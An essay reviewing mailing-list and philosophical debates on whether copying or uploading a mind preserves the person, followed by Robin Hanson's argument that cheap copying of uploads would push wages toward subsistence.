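Leevi Marttila suggested telling one man that he was the original and the other that he was the copy. The two could then talk it over, and the copy's curiosity might overcome his instinct to survive. Clark replied that they would no longer be perfect copies, because they had heard different things. If they thought the labels meaningless, as he did, the news would change them so little that both would still make the same choice. Someone who thought the labels mattered would be badly shaken to learn that he was the copy, and his state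 of mind would no longer even roughly match the original's. Clark added that lying to both men by swapping the labels would change nothing about the experiment.

This is a good argument that the label "original" doesn't matter, but it doesn't solve the volcano problem. Clark had already said that two identical prizewinners could toss a coin, and two identical men at a crater could do the same. The loser would then have to decide whether to jump, knowing that a man who had been identical to him until the coin landed would live.

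Clark's posts from two days later imply that he would refuse. He wrote that he didn't want to die under any circumstances, and that dying meant "having a last thought". An exact copy made an hour earlier would not save him, because nobody would carry on from the thoughts he had during that hour. He wanted the copy made "right now", which for human beings meant within about a second or two. The loser of the coin toss would have a last thought on the way down that the other man never shared.

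Clark explained the figure more fully in December 2000. He wrote that two phonographs playing the same song are not playing two songs, and that for a second or two after copying, both brains would be working in the same way. After that they would begin to think different things, and destroying either one would lose thoughts the other didn't have.

### Finney's sleeper

Newstrom had asked the list a series of similar questions, such as whether you would become a slave if your copy stayed free, or take a pay cut if your copy kept its full salary. Finney said no, because a slave and a free man have different thoughts, so once their lives differ, the person who is suffering no longer has a copy. Like Clark, he wanted a copy that matched his current mental state, and thought one made even a few minutes earlier would not be good enough.

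Finney proposed a case that meets this condition. In it, he goes to sleep, and somebody makes him completely unconscious, copies him, destroys the original and lets the copy wake up. The sleeper forms no thoughts between the copying and the destruction, so the copy has every memory that the original had, including the memory of any fear he felt beforehand. In the volcano case, by contrast, the man who jumps has thoughts that the survivor will never remember.

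Objections about diverging memories therefore don't apply. Someone who still thinks the sleeper has died must say that a person can die without losing any memory, plan or experience, only because one physical process stopped and another took over. This denies step 4, and the objector can't appeal to the horror of jumping into lava to support the denial.

Finney also asked Newstrom to imagine being an upload already. He asked whether Newstrom would have died if his program was paused for a moment, if it was saved to disk and reloaded, if it was reloaded on a different computer, or if it was suspended, sent across a network and restarted on other machines. The last case is a software version of Moravec's matter transmitter. The questions are hardest for someone who is willing to upload but fears copying, because an operator might do all four as routine maintenance.

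### How old a copy can be

Clark and Finney wanted a copy with no gap at all, or almost none. Others on their side would accept a much older one, and their limits range from a single bit of difference to many years:

| Who | Close enough to be the same person | Too old or too different |
|---|---|---|
| Leitl, as Corbin understood him | identical to the last bit | any difference |
| Clark | a second or two | a few minutes |
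| Finney | no unshared experience | a few minutes |
| Moravec | a short while | a year of separate life |
| Jenkins | under a month | over five years |
| Corbin | a year, probably a decade | perhaps two decades |

The issue came up in August 1998 over a plan that Jenkins (1998), in *Uploading*, called voluntary amnesia. An upload agrees in advance to make 100 numbered copies of itself, each with its own assignment. After ten hours the copies end and the original carries on. Henri Kluytmans, another list member, thought losing up to five hours did not matter much, since a concussion can cause the same loss. Clark disagreed because the most recent hours seem the most real to us, and in this case they included the hour in which the copy had to decide about its own death.

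Randall Randall thought Clark had changed his mind about copies. Clark denied it in a reply that Jenkins later quoted. Clark said that nobody with an up-to-date backup can have a last thought, but that copy number 87 would spend ten hours heading towards one. His position was consistent, since he had always cared whether a train of thought continued, whichever body it was in.

Joe Jenkins defined identity more loosely, as a "fuzzy area" among all possible information processors, with its boundaries set by what the ego recognises as itself. He pictured a space in which every point is one possible state of a mind. His present state is a point, and his life so far is a line leading to it. The region that counts as him surrounds that point, and it includes nearby states he has never been in but leaves out his infancy. Under normal circumstances he placed the region's edge between one month and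 five years in the past, and he expected this to vary a good deal from person to person.

He then imagined that by 2010 a scanner could record a living brain by shining pulses of light through it. A scan would take four hours and fill a 400-terabyte file, and people on middle incomes could afford one every two weeks. In his scenario, Jenkins, Clark and Randall are on a jet that will crash in three minutes. All of them made backups the week before. Randall is terrified and Clark is sweating and praying, but Jenkins laughs at them and jumps out of the door to enjoy the fall. He told the list that he seemed to be the only person on it, and so probably in the world, with this idea of identity.

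Moravec had described much the same comfort twelve years earlier, but more soberly. He wrote that a recent tape would save most of you in a fatal accident, but it would hold a slightly different person, and something would be lost. He also expected the fear to remain, as "an evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past". That would explain Clark's trembling as a reflex, but Clark also had a reason for it, because he thought a week-old backup would not save him.

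### Corbin's frozen duplicate

Lee Corbin made the most sustained attempt to persuade people to drop the stricter limits. In June 2001 he objected to Leitl's remark that identity in a simulation requires the system's state to match "down to a single bit", answering that people don't become someone else when a neuron dies or a hair falls out. He defined a "close duplicate" as a process running somewhere else that differs from you by a few minutes of normal life, or at most a few days. He also required that neither of you have all of the other's memories plus some extra ones.

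The next day, Corbin gave the list a test he had used for over thirty years. You enter a room and find a duplicate of yourself, made a few minutes ago and frozen in a block of ice. On the ice is a briefcase containing ten million dollars. You can let somebody disintegrate the duplicate and the money, or agree to be disintegrated yourself, in which case the duplicate thaws and takes the money to the bank.

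The frozen man doesn't fit Corbin's definition, because he isn't running and you have all his memories plus a few minutes more. When a member called gts later described the frozen man as a subset of the living person, Corbin asked whether gts became a subset of himself whenever he forgot something. It's a fair reply, but it means Corbin had dropped the condition about extra memories.

Corbin said he would take the money, and that his friends would recognise the same character by his enormous grin when he came back from the bank. He would have lost a few minutes of memory and would carry on as usual the next morning. He knew of only a few others who would make the same choice, among them Hanson, Clark and Mike Perry, whose book *Forever for All* he recommended as the fullest account of the theory. Smigrodzki (2001), a neurologist in Pittsburgh, made the same choice the following day. He said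 he would have preferred a version in which he died fighting an evil world government.

Choosing the money doesn't prove that somebody holds the pattern view. Yudkowsky said in October 2002 that some people might be willing to die so that a different person, almost exactly like them, could have ten million dollars to spend on the same goals. Parents make sacrifices like this without believing they are their children. To separate this motive from belief in the pattern view, Corbin would have had to offer money that the duplicate could spend only on selfish pleasures.

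Corbin had also been wrong about Clark, at least on the test as Corbin stated it. Clark said that same month that he would take the money, except that "a few minutes ago" was far too long, because he didn't want time to think that this was his very last thought. He called it a matter of what one was comfortable with, and said the test had no wrong answer.

Corbin thought only Clark's attitude needed to change. Someone who takes the sedative midazolam at 11:00 and goes to sleep at midnight, he said, will remember nothing after 11:30, yet nobody thinks the person awake at 11:45 is about to die. Like the man who chooses to be disintegrated, the sleeper has a last thought that nobody will remember. The obvious difference is that the sleeper's own brain carries on, but the reply is strong against Clark in particular because he had said he didn't care what happened to the atoms in his body.

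Corbin applied the same reasoning to a much longer gap. Suppose somebody copied you 60 days ago and the copy has been in a dungeon in Angola ever since. Most people would say that you die if you are disintegrated now. Now suppose instead that you lose your last 60 days of memory and then spend 60 days in the dungeon yourself. Many people would accept that for enough money, and they wouldn't call it death. Corbin pointed out that, once the dates are adjusted, both stories end with a prisoner who remembers your life up to the copying, followed by 60 days in a cell. He concluded that anyone who treats them differently must believe in some non-material part of the self.

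That conclusion again depends on step 4. The two stories end in the same state, but in one a single living body goes through everything, and in the other a body is destroyed. An opponent can think this difference matters without believing in anything non-material. The Angola case does show that losing two months of memory cannot be what makes the copy's survival worthless, because people put up with that loss when no copying is involved.

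The member gts raised a different objection. If he had a religious conversion after his last backup and devoted his life to the god Thor, would the unbelieving backup still be him? Corbin agreed that the two might rightly count as different people, but thought such cases extremely rare. He didn't believe that he had become a different person within any single decade. He thought that if he died and last year's backup replaced him, his friends would find the same Lee, slightly thinner and with less grey hair.

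Gts also compared duplicates to identical twins, who are clearly two people. Corbin (2002) replied that twins have had years to grow apart, while his duplicates had had only seconds or minutes. He accepted that ten years after copying, two duplicates might differ as much as ten-year-old twins. For Corbin, survival depends on how much the person has changed since the copy was made, and this concession and the Thor case together make a copy's age only a rough guide to that. A backup made the day before a conversion could therefore fail to save someone, even though a ten-year-old backup would have saved the same person if they had led a quieter life.

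Corbin also described what a person about to be copied should expect. In June 2001 he wrote that if machines are about to duplicate you to both Spitsbergen and Honolulu, you should pack a warm coat and a swimming suit, because you will be in both places. He didn't mean that one mind would feel the cold and the sun together, since the duplicates would have no contact. J. Goard, another member, would have expected to end up as one of the two at random. Corbin asked what could make that true, unless a soul went to one island and left a zombie on the other.

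## The view that a copy is someone else, and the view that identity is not what matters

Harvey Newstrom expected the same machines as Clark and Finney, but he didn't want a copy to live in his place. In November 1997 he told the list that copying to avoid death looked like "a semantic smoke-and-mirrors trick", because it only gives the copy the original's name. He argued that after being copied he would still see the world from his own body, and that if somebody then killed that body, he would feel the pain, lose consciousness and stop experiencing anything. He saw no reason to allow this just because a double promised to carry on for him.

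Newstrom held the continuity view, that a person survives only through an unbroken physical or conscious process, which a copy lacks. Den Otter refused destructive scanning for much the same reason. Newstrom's questions about slavery and pay cuts were part of this argument. He also asked whether Finney would give up sex while a copy slept with his spouse. Newstrom regarded death, a permanent loss of pleasure, as the most extreme of these sacrifices, and didn't see why anyone who refused the others would accept it.

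Finney answered that he would accept death only if the copy matched him up to the last moment. Newstrom replied the next day that killing the original would itself end the match. Finney agreed that the two become different people if the original lives. Newstrom argued that killing the original just silences "the only witness who would object" and doesn't turn the copy into him. The dead man's friends would notice no difference and call the experiment a success.

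The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, put much the same reasoning into three steps, using himself as the example:

1. If a scan leaves Dave's body alive, the upload is not Dave.
2. If the upload is not Dave in that case, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his body.
3. So Dave does not survive destructive uploading.

The first step looks natural because most people would say that the man with Dave's body keeps Dave's possessions and friends. The second step is persuasive because destroying a body in one room seems to make no difference to an upload in another.

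Randall Randall put the objection to Clark more bluntly in July 1998. Clark had imagined an exact duplicate of the Earth, a billion light years away, where everything happens in step with events here. Somebody holds a gun to Clark's head on both planets. One gun fires and the other misfires. Clark said nobody had died, since every thought the dead man had was also in the survivor's head. "But if no one died, who is that dead guy?" Randall asked. He agreed with Clark about every physical event in the story, but thought the man who used to own the body had died, however little this affected his double.

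### Accepting gradual uploading but not scanning

Some people who held the continuity view were willing to upload gradually. Holger Wagner wrote in November 1997 that copying his brain would leave him as he was and create another being. Adding technology to a living brain piece by piece seemed different to him, because consciousness could get used to each addition. He believed a consciousness can exist only in a single connected system, so it could never move to a separate machine in one jump. Randall also insisted on continuity of consciousness "even while uploading".

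The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit devised a test of this distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A surgeon has exact replicas of the hundred parts that make up a patient's brain. In one version, the surgeon swaps the parts one at a time, connecting each new part to the rest of the brain before the next swap. In the other, the surgeon removes all the old parts and then puts in all the new ones. Both operations produce the same brain from the same parts, and only the order of the steps differs.

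Max More made the distinction harder to defend in *The Diachronic Self, Chapter 1* (2014), part of a doctoral dissertation he had finished in 1995. He supposed that the patient was under anaesthetic in both versions and so would feel no difference between them. He imagined a robot surgeon so fast that each new part touched the old ones for only a few nanoseconds. He couldn't see how such brief contact could make the difference between life and death.

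The anaesthetic is a problem for anyone who thinks an unbroken stream of consciousness is what matters, because it interrupts the stream in both versions, as it does in ordinary surgery. They could instead say that what matters is that the brain keeps working without a break. But then they need to say how long a new part must work beside the old ones, and any figure looks arbitrary.

Chalmers imagined replacing 1% of a brain each month for 100 months, then doing the same over hours, minutes and seconds. If one small replacement could kill a person, the everyday death of neurons might be killing people too. He thought the best reply for the continuity view was that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old brain to the new one. A ship that gets new planks over many years is still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. But he noted that people can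 more or less decide whether to call it the same ship, whereas whether a patient survives seems to be a deeper question.

The distinction survives these arguments, but with some difficulty. Many small steps can connect different things, as a long series of shades connects red to yellow, so More's fast surgeon doesn't prove that both operations are equally safe. A harder problem arises if the surgeon keeps the hundred old parts and reassembles them. A second person then wakes up with the patient's memories and a brain made entirely of its original matter. Anyone who believes that gradual replacement preserved the patient must say that this second person is the newcomer.

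Chalmers considered gradual uploading the safest method and was fairly confident that a person would survive it. It would satisfy people who care about memories and character and people who care about an unbroken process, but not those who think a person is a living animal.

### Bostrom on careless words

Clark had called himself an adjective, and somebody else preferred to be a verb. Nick Bostrom said both were making category mistakes, because adjectives and verbs are words, and words aren't alive. Lee Daniel Crocker defended the idea behind the slogan, the difference between hardware and software. He thought most people on the list would agree that "I" refers to software. He considered it a matter of linguistic convention whether "I" means one particular running instance or the pattern that all instances share.

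Bostrom had some sympathy with this but called it controversial. Suppose we define one word, "I#1", to include a person's upload, and another, "I#2", to exclude it. Someone deciding whether to upload still has to work out which of the two to care about. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole dispute is about words, since a definition that favored Clark's view would not have made Newstrom any less afraid of the scanner.

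On 16 November Bostrom called the phrase "mental state" a bit ambiguous. He argued that "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary" contain the same concepts but express different thoughts, so a person can't be just a collection of concepts, and a description of the person must include how the concepts fit together. He also asked whether feelings, values and desires were part of what makes someone who they are. Clark accepted both points but denied that the phrase was ambiguous, because he thought the brain must be equivalent to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that is always in one exact state.

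That reply created a problem for Clark. If a mental state is as exact as a computer's, two minds are in the same state only when every detail matches. But Clark also believed that he is still the same person after drinking a cup of coffee, and that two copies remain one person for a second or two. Both beliefs require a looser idea of sameness than an exact match.

### Corbin's seven attitudes

In June 2001 Lee Corbin sorted the positions he had met in over thirty years of arguing about identity. He ranked them from the most sceptical about duplicates to the least:

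| Attitude | What the person accepts | Where the person stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Travel by space warp | Any disassembly of their atoms |
| 2 | Disassembly and rebuilding from the same atoms | Rebuilding from different atoms |
| 3 | Teleportation using new atoms | A delay before the original's destruction |
| 4 | Teleportation | Backups, which preserve only a former self |
| 5 | Backups that have never run | A duplicate that has begun a life of its own |
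| 6 | Survival as the most similar duplicate | Survival as all the duplicates |
| 7 | Survival as every sufficiently similar duplicate | – |

Newstrom belongs near the top of the scale, though it is unclear whether he would have objected to a machine that rebuilt him from his own atoms. Finney, who wanted no unshared experience, is closest to the third attitude. Clark doesn't fit a single attitude, because he rejected week-old backups, which puts him at the fourth, but agreed with Corbin that a person can survive as several duplicates at once. Wagner doesn't fit the scale either, since he would let machines slowly replace his whole brain but thought a copy would be somebody else.

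Corbin said he held the seventh attitude and admitted that its consequences were hard to accept emotionally. Since he counted past duplicates as well as future ones, he had to say that, logically, he anticipated last night's dinner as much as tonight's. Few people would go that far, because anticipation is normally about the future.

The sixth attitude is Corbin's version of the closest continuer theory, which the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. According to More, Nozick held that a later person is the same as an earlier one only if the later person's characteristics grow out of the earlier person's, the resemblance is close enough, and no rival comes as close. If a scan destroys Dave's body, the upload is his closest continuer, so Dave survives. If the body lives, it is the closest continuer, and the upload is someone else. Someone who holds the theory therefore accepts the first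 step of Chalmers' argument and rejects the second.

Nozick cited experiments by the psychologist Shimon Ullman as support. People watched an object disappear behind a screen and another emerge from the far side. If the second object came out at a new angle or after a delay, they assumed something had struck the first one behind the screen. If two objects emerged, they picked the one that better matched the original's angle and speed. The experiments show how people keep track of moving objects, but the fact that viewers treat two things as one doesn't show whether a patient should expect to wake up.

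Nozick also described an awkward case in which surgeons move half of a dying patient's brain into a healthy body, but the old body lives for another hour with the other half. If the old body had died at once, the patient would have survived in the new one. Nozick thought it unfair that a person should be "doomed by an echo of his former self". He considered saying that the patient moves to the new body when the old one dies, but didn't settle on this answer.

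Corbin called Nozick's theory nearly incoherent, since "hidden celestial machinery" would have to carry a person's soul to one duplicate and not the others. The theory doesn't need such machinery, just as somebody becomes the tallest person in a room when a taller one leaves, without receiving anything. But being the tallest depends on who else is in the room, and most people don't think their survival depends on other people in that way. Newstrom had the same objection. He accepted that killing the original would leave the copy as the closest thing to him, but he didn't think that made the copy him.

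### Survival without identity

Parfit drew a different conclusion from cases of division. Suppose surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both halves work well. The two resulting people have equally good claims to be the original. They can't both be identical to the original, because then they would be identical to each other.

In June 2001, Corbin objected that if a machine turns person A into B and C, then on Newstrom's view B is A and C is A, but B is not C. Newstrom answered that B and C both continue A but don't continue each other. Corbin preferred to say that all three are one person.

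Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. He thought people should care about psychological links, which one person can have to several later people. A link can be a memory, an intention that the person later carries out, or a lasting trait. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next. They are psychologically continuous if a chain of strong connections joins them, so an old woman can be continuous with a child whose life she has forgotten.

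More (2000), in *Identity, copies, and survival*, offered the list the view that identity is not what matters as a way to end some of the argument. He suspected that Clark was talking about exact similarity while Newstrom was talking about being one and the same thing. If somebody copied More exactly, he would regard both resulting people as his survivors, with equally good claims, though neither would be one and the same person as him. If one of them died, he thought the other's life would partly make up for it, and more so the more recently they had divided. He saw no difference between surviving as a 95% accurate copy and being revived from cryonic suspension with 95% fidelity.

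The view that identity is not what matters avoids the contradiction of three people who both are and aren't the same person, without implying that anyone should anticipate eating last night's dinner. It does little to address Newstrom's fear, which was about what he would experience next rather than about logic. Parfit's followers can answer only that once we know which later people have his memories and plans, there is nothing more to know, and anyone who can't believe that still has a reason to refuse to be scanned.

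### What has to connect the copy to the original

More's dissertation asks what kind of cause must link an earlier person to a later one. More compared four answers using five cases, three of them about Francis Bacon, the philosopher who died in 1626:

| Case | Normal cause only | Any reliable cause | Any cause (More's view) | No causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons move a brain into a cloned body | survives | survives | survives | survives |
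| A transporter rebuilds a traveller in Tokyo | dies | survives | survives | survives |
| Scientists reconstruct Bacon from traces of his life | dies | dies | survives | survives |
| Someone creates every possible person, including a perfect Bacon | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| A perfect Bacon appears by pure chance | dies | dies | dies | survives only on the most radical version |

Max More thought a cause could be unreliable and still preserve a person. In Parfit's second operation, the surgeon might have a heart attack before putting in the new parts, but that risk doesn't matter if the operation succeeds. However, More did not think a person could survive by coincidence. In the third case, the scientists rebuild Bacon because he existed and give him the character he had, whereas in the last two cases the new Bacon would be exactly the same if the old one had never lived. Under Corbin's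 seventh attitude, all five cases preserve the person, since the later process only has to be similar enough.

In the dissertation's *Abstract* (2014), More disagreed with Parfit about what the theory implies for how people should live. He denied that Parfit's theory makes life less deep or death less significant. He also thought Parfit put too much weight on direct connections in judging how much to care about one's future. Suppose one person loses half of their characteristics and gains nothing, while another loses half but gains centuries of new experience. Both are 50% connected to their earlier selves, but almost everyone would prefer the second future.

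In *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2006) devised a case that is hard for More's position. A machine reads two people's brains bit by bit, destroys them, and writes a single new brain. It copies the bits that match, and when two bits differ, it opens a sealed envelope containing an instruction about which brain to follow. If survival depends on psychological links, then who survives depends on that instruction.

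Now suppose the two brains match exactly. The machine never opens the envelope, but the instruction still determines which brain the result would have followed if they had differed. It seems absurd that an unread note could determine who lives. Corbin could easily reply that two exactly matching brains belong to one person. More could say that both people survive, but Pruss objected that the new brain resembles one of them only by coincidence, and More had ruled out survival by coincidence. Pruss said he wasn't entirely convinced by his own arguments, but this one shows that "any cause" needs a more exact definition.

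Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, takes an even more relaxed view in *what counts as death*. He regards his past and future selves as, in a deep sense, other people he happens to care about, so he would be content for someone to vaporise him and make a copy elsewhere.

### How selection would favour people who like copying

In 2005 Finney argued that if people could copy themselves, those who welcomed it would become more common, whether or not they were right about identity. He compared copying to biological reproduction. He imagined a choice between tossing a coin to decide whether you are tortured and making several copies, one of whom is tortured. Selection favours the second option because it leaves more of you. Finney expected that people who had lived with copying for long enough would work as hard to make a copy as people now do to avoid death.

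Hanson argued in 1994 that fast, cheap replication could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. The same reasoning applies to short-lived copies, such as those in Jenkins' plan for voluntary amnesia. Uploads who think of a copy's end as forgetting an afternoon can send out a hundred copies on errands, so they will earn more and be able to afford more lasting copies than uploads who would think of this as a hundred deaths and do the errands alone.

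Selection doesn't always take effect quickly. Humans evolved under strong pressure to reproduce, yet many use contraception and have small families. Laws could also limit copying.

Newstrom could accept the prediction without changing his mind, because a population descended from people who used scanners would believe that scanners were safe even if each scan had killed somebody. Hara Ra, another list member, had described how the same belief might arise in one person if each copy were given a vivid sensation of moving out of the old body and into the new one. After a few dozen rounds, the latest copy would remember moving every time and would not fear the next destruction, but each earlier copy had also expected to continue as the next one.

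### Chalmers and the surveys

Copying can't be a way to survive if the copy feels nothing, and Chalmers used a thought experiment about gradual replacement to argue that it would feel something. Surgeons replace neurons one by one with circuits that behave in exactly the same way. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have ended it. If it faded, patients might come to see in black and white while behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that consciousness would remain.

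This is a plausible argument but not a proof. The patients Yudkowsky described, who didn't know that one of their arms was paralysed, show that people can be badly wrong about themselves. But those patients had brain damage, while the ones Chalmers imagined would function perfectly. Chalmers also pointed out that the conclusion doesn't settle who the upload is, because an exact twin would have the same kind of experiences as him and still be another person. He leaned towards thinking that destructive uploading preserves the person, but was unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

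In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 54% of the 1,016 philosophers who gave an opinion on uploading accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death, and 27% towards the view that it is survival. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports a more even split on a transporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. The psychological view of identity was still the most popular, at 44%, compared with 19% for the biological view.

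Doubts about whether a computer can be conscious may explain part of the difference between the two machines. Only 33% of respondents favoured functionalism about consciousness, and 39% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. The uploading question described a brain replaced by a digital emulation but didn't say whether the replacement was gradual, a detail Chalmers, Wagner and Randall all thought important.

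People interested in cryonics are much more comfortable with the idea. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. The survey's writer found this baffling. The two groups' answers suggest that a working scanner would divide the public, though they don't show who is right.

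### What evidence could change

Experiments could show whether an upload keeps a person's memories and character, and how much a scan loses. If important memories depended on something no scanner could record, even Corbin would have a reason to refuse. Researchers could also observe how people's attitudes change after part of their brain is replaced, and whether those who welcome copying multiply.

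Consciousness is harder to test, because a patient with a good replacement part would say the same things as before even if their experience had changed. A well-supported theory of which physical systems are conscious would help, but it could still leave open whether a conscious upload was the original person.

No proposed experiment would help answer that last question. Everyone in these debates expects the copy to wake up and say that it is the original, and expects the original, if still alive, to say that he is still here. Newstrom told Corbin that wanting backups was no reason to believe in them, and that people should determine scientifically what was true before relying on one. Corbin answered that if science had a straightforward answer, the argument would have ended long ago. He expected people to find out what worked best and then decide what they liked. Newstrom worried that anyone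 who could report that copying worked would be a copy.

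## How copying would drive wages down

A copy can do the original's job whether or not it is the same person, so the argument about wages doesn't depend on settling the disagreement between Newstrom and Corbin. It assumes that the supply of trained workers can grow faster than the rest of the economy and that a few people are willing to copy themselves.

### Poverty in Nanoland

In his 1990 post, Hanson asked what each of his three ages would be like for himself, for a typical person, and for the people who hold most of the wealth. Nearly everyone does well in the Replication age, but in the Uploading age some do better than others. Anyone who wants to can then multiply much faster than total wealth grows, and the average wealth per copy may fall until most copies are "at the edge of poverty".

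A poor upload, as he defined it, has most of its capital tied up in its body. It spends most of its time managing that capital, because its mind will be erased if it goes bankrupt. It accepts harsh and alien working conditions, and many like it die anyway. An upload on fast hardware could sell that hardware and move to something slower and cheaper. But a mind tuned to one speed may compete badly at another, so one setback could lead to a series of moves to cheaper and cheaper machines.

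Copying would be voluntary, and Hanson thought that people who were already rich when uploading began could live in luxury without copying themselves. But he expected most of the economy to involve copies, because he guessed that they would be the best investment available. If they were, people who refused to copy would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth. In his example of mining an asteroid, a thousand or a million minds with half a billion simple digging machines would do better than one mind directing a billion machines.

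The guess about investment is the weakest step. Whether a million minds are worth half a billion diggers depends on what each costs and how much supervision a digger needs, and Hanson gave no figures for either. He also didn't discuss in the post how a market would set an upload's pay. He ended by asking readers where the argument went wrong.

### The contract lawyer

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay to have her copied. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

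If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy may not need a gift, because it can borrow the price of its brain and body and still have a life worth living after the repayments. Suppose, with invented figures, that the loan costs $20,000 a year and that power, repairs and whatever else makes life tolerable cost another $10,000, so the copy breaks even at $30,000. If contract lawyers earn $100,000, both the lawyer and the lender have good reason to go ahead.

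They also have good reason to copy again. Each new lawyer competes with the others and lowers the wage a little, but at $90,000 or $50,000 making another copy is still profitable. This lawyer stops only when the wage gets close to $30,000. If a rival upload needs only $5,000 on top of the loan, the rival keeps copying until the wage is near $25,000, and the first lawyer's copies have to leave the trade or accept less. Hanson concluded that pay would quickly fall to near the lowest wage that any one upload contract lawyer would accept. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the old ones would have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the lawyers would be copies of one person.

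Most uploads could refuse to take part without changing this result. A few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. In a later interview with Gizmodo, Hanson listed what the wage for a job would have to cover:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware for one upload
- the cost of training an upload for the job, divided by the number of trained copies
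- whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that kind of work.

If one copy family, meaning all the copies descended from one person, is much better at a job than anyone else, it can charge more than its costs. The extra pay could be large. In the 1994 article, Hanson thought some families might decide centrally how many copies to make to control prices. They might sell their work for much more than it costs to supply, as software companies do, to recover the cost of training.

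Wages would also fall in trades where no upload had experience. If a trade pays more than an upload's minimum plus the cost of learning the work, somebody can lend a copy the money to learn it. Hanson expected some delay, because people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. In creative trades, a large family of copies might do poorly because its members all think alike.

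In July 2000 Billy Brown told the list that if uploads already existed, copying one would be a multi-million-dollar operation that took highly paid specialists weeks or months. Hanson replied that scanning a brain would take a lot of work, but that an upload is software, which is easy to copy onto another machine of the same kind. He was right about the labour, but copies that work at the same time each need their own machine. As long as each machine is a roomful of hardware, as Bradbury expected, nobody will lend a copy the money to compete with a human lawyer. Wages start to fall only when the hardware's yearly cost drops below what the lawyer earns.

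### Why human population growth hasn't done this

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall to near subsistence. An Econlib reviewer of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* called this model a colossal failure for biological humans, but thought it would finally apply to minds that can be copied like software.

The Malthusian model described human history fairly well until the industrial revolution. Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, estimated that the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, slowly enough for population to catch up and keep most people near subsistence. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, and population hasn't kept pace.

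People are biologically able to have enough children for the population to outgrow the economy, but most don't want that many. In a footnote to the 1994 article, Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious group who had averaged nine children per family for a century. If everyone did the same, with 30 years between generations, the population would double about every 14 years, slightly faster than the economy. Hanson thought that natural selection would eventually favour people who want families that large, but that would take longer than a few centuries, which is only about a dozen generations. He also expected economic growth to keep accelerating until the economy grew faster than people could have babies. Wealth per person would then have to rise, at least until somebody invented artificial wombs or growth ran short of raw materials or new knowledge.

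Copying removes this protection, because nobody has to raise a copy to adulthood or teach it a profession. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories can make new brains and bodies, if somebody pays for them. If the number doubled every year, one lawyer would become about a thousand in ten years, an increase that would take the Hutterites nearly 140 years.

### A thousand times as many workers

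How far wages fall also depends on how well the extra workers can use the existing land, buildings and machines. The following illustration is not Hanson's, but it uses the kind of formula he mentioned in 1994, in which output is a product of powers of labour and other capital:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is total output, K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. Under competition, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output. The owner of a machine likewise earns what one more machine would add. Differentiating the formula gives both:

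wage = (2/3) × (K/L)^(1/3)

return on capital = (1/3) × (L/K)^(2/3)

If capital K stays fixed while labor L grows 1,000-fold, capital per worker falls to a thousandth of its earlier level. The wage is proportional to the cube root of capital per worker, so it falls to a tenth. Output and the return on capital both rise by a factor of 1,000^(2/3), or 100.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
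| Capital | 1 | 1 |
| Workers | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total output | 1 | 100 |
| Wage per worker | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| All wages together | 0.67 | 67 |
| Return on each unit of capital | 0.33 | 33 |

Brown also objected in July 2000 that Hanson had considered only the supply of labour. He argued that uploads also spend money, which would offset some of the pressure on wages. Hanson replied that fully including this effect does not change the result. In the illustration, all 100 units of output are somebody's income, so there is a hundred times as much to spend, but wages still fall because each worker has only a thousandth as much capital to work with.

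Brown's case is stronger if capital can grow. A hundredfold return gives investors a strong reason to build more machines, and if K also rises a thousandfold, the wage returns to its starting level. But at that wage another copy is again very profitable, so lenders would pay for more. The wage can stay high only if other capital keeps growing at least as fast as the number of copies, or if the hardware for a copy remains expensive. The formula shows how many copies it takes to push the wage down to a given level, and the cost of a copy determines where the wage stops falling.

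Employers would also organise work differently. In the illustration, labour becomes a thousand times cheaper relative to capital, so Hanson expected low-paid uploads to use fewer computers and other aids than better-paid workers do. His asteroid mine had more minds and fewer diggers for the same reason.

### Two floors under the wage

Hanson distinguished two limits on how far wages could fall. Wages reach a values limit when almost no capable, versatile upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. They reach a subsistence limit when uploads can't live on less, because a lower standard of living would make them so much less productive that their wages wouldn't cover even that standard.

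In the lawyer's case, part of the $10,000 buys power and repairs, and the rest buys whatever she insists on before she will agree to a copy. If everybody's values stayed as they are now, wages would reach the values limit first, because few people suited to becoming productive uploads would work for subsistence. Hanson didn't expect that limit to hold, since the uploads who insist on least would make the most copies. But he didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because cutting an hour's rest would save nothing if it made an upload work worse for the remainder of the day.

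The subsistence wage for uploads would fall as computers got cheaper, because an upload mainly needs hardware and power. Human beings need food and housing, and cheaper computers do little to lower those prices. Wages could therefore keep falling long after uploads reached subsistence, without making them any poorer, and drop below what a human being can live on. Hanson thought wages would probably fall to subsistence. *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that people would fail to use cheap, fast copying until the typical copy's income was near that level.

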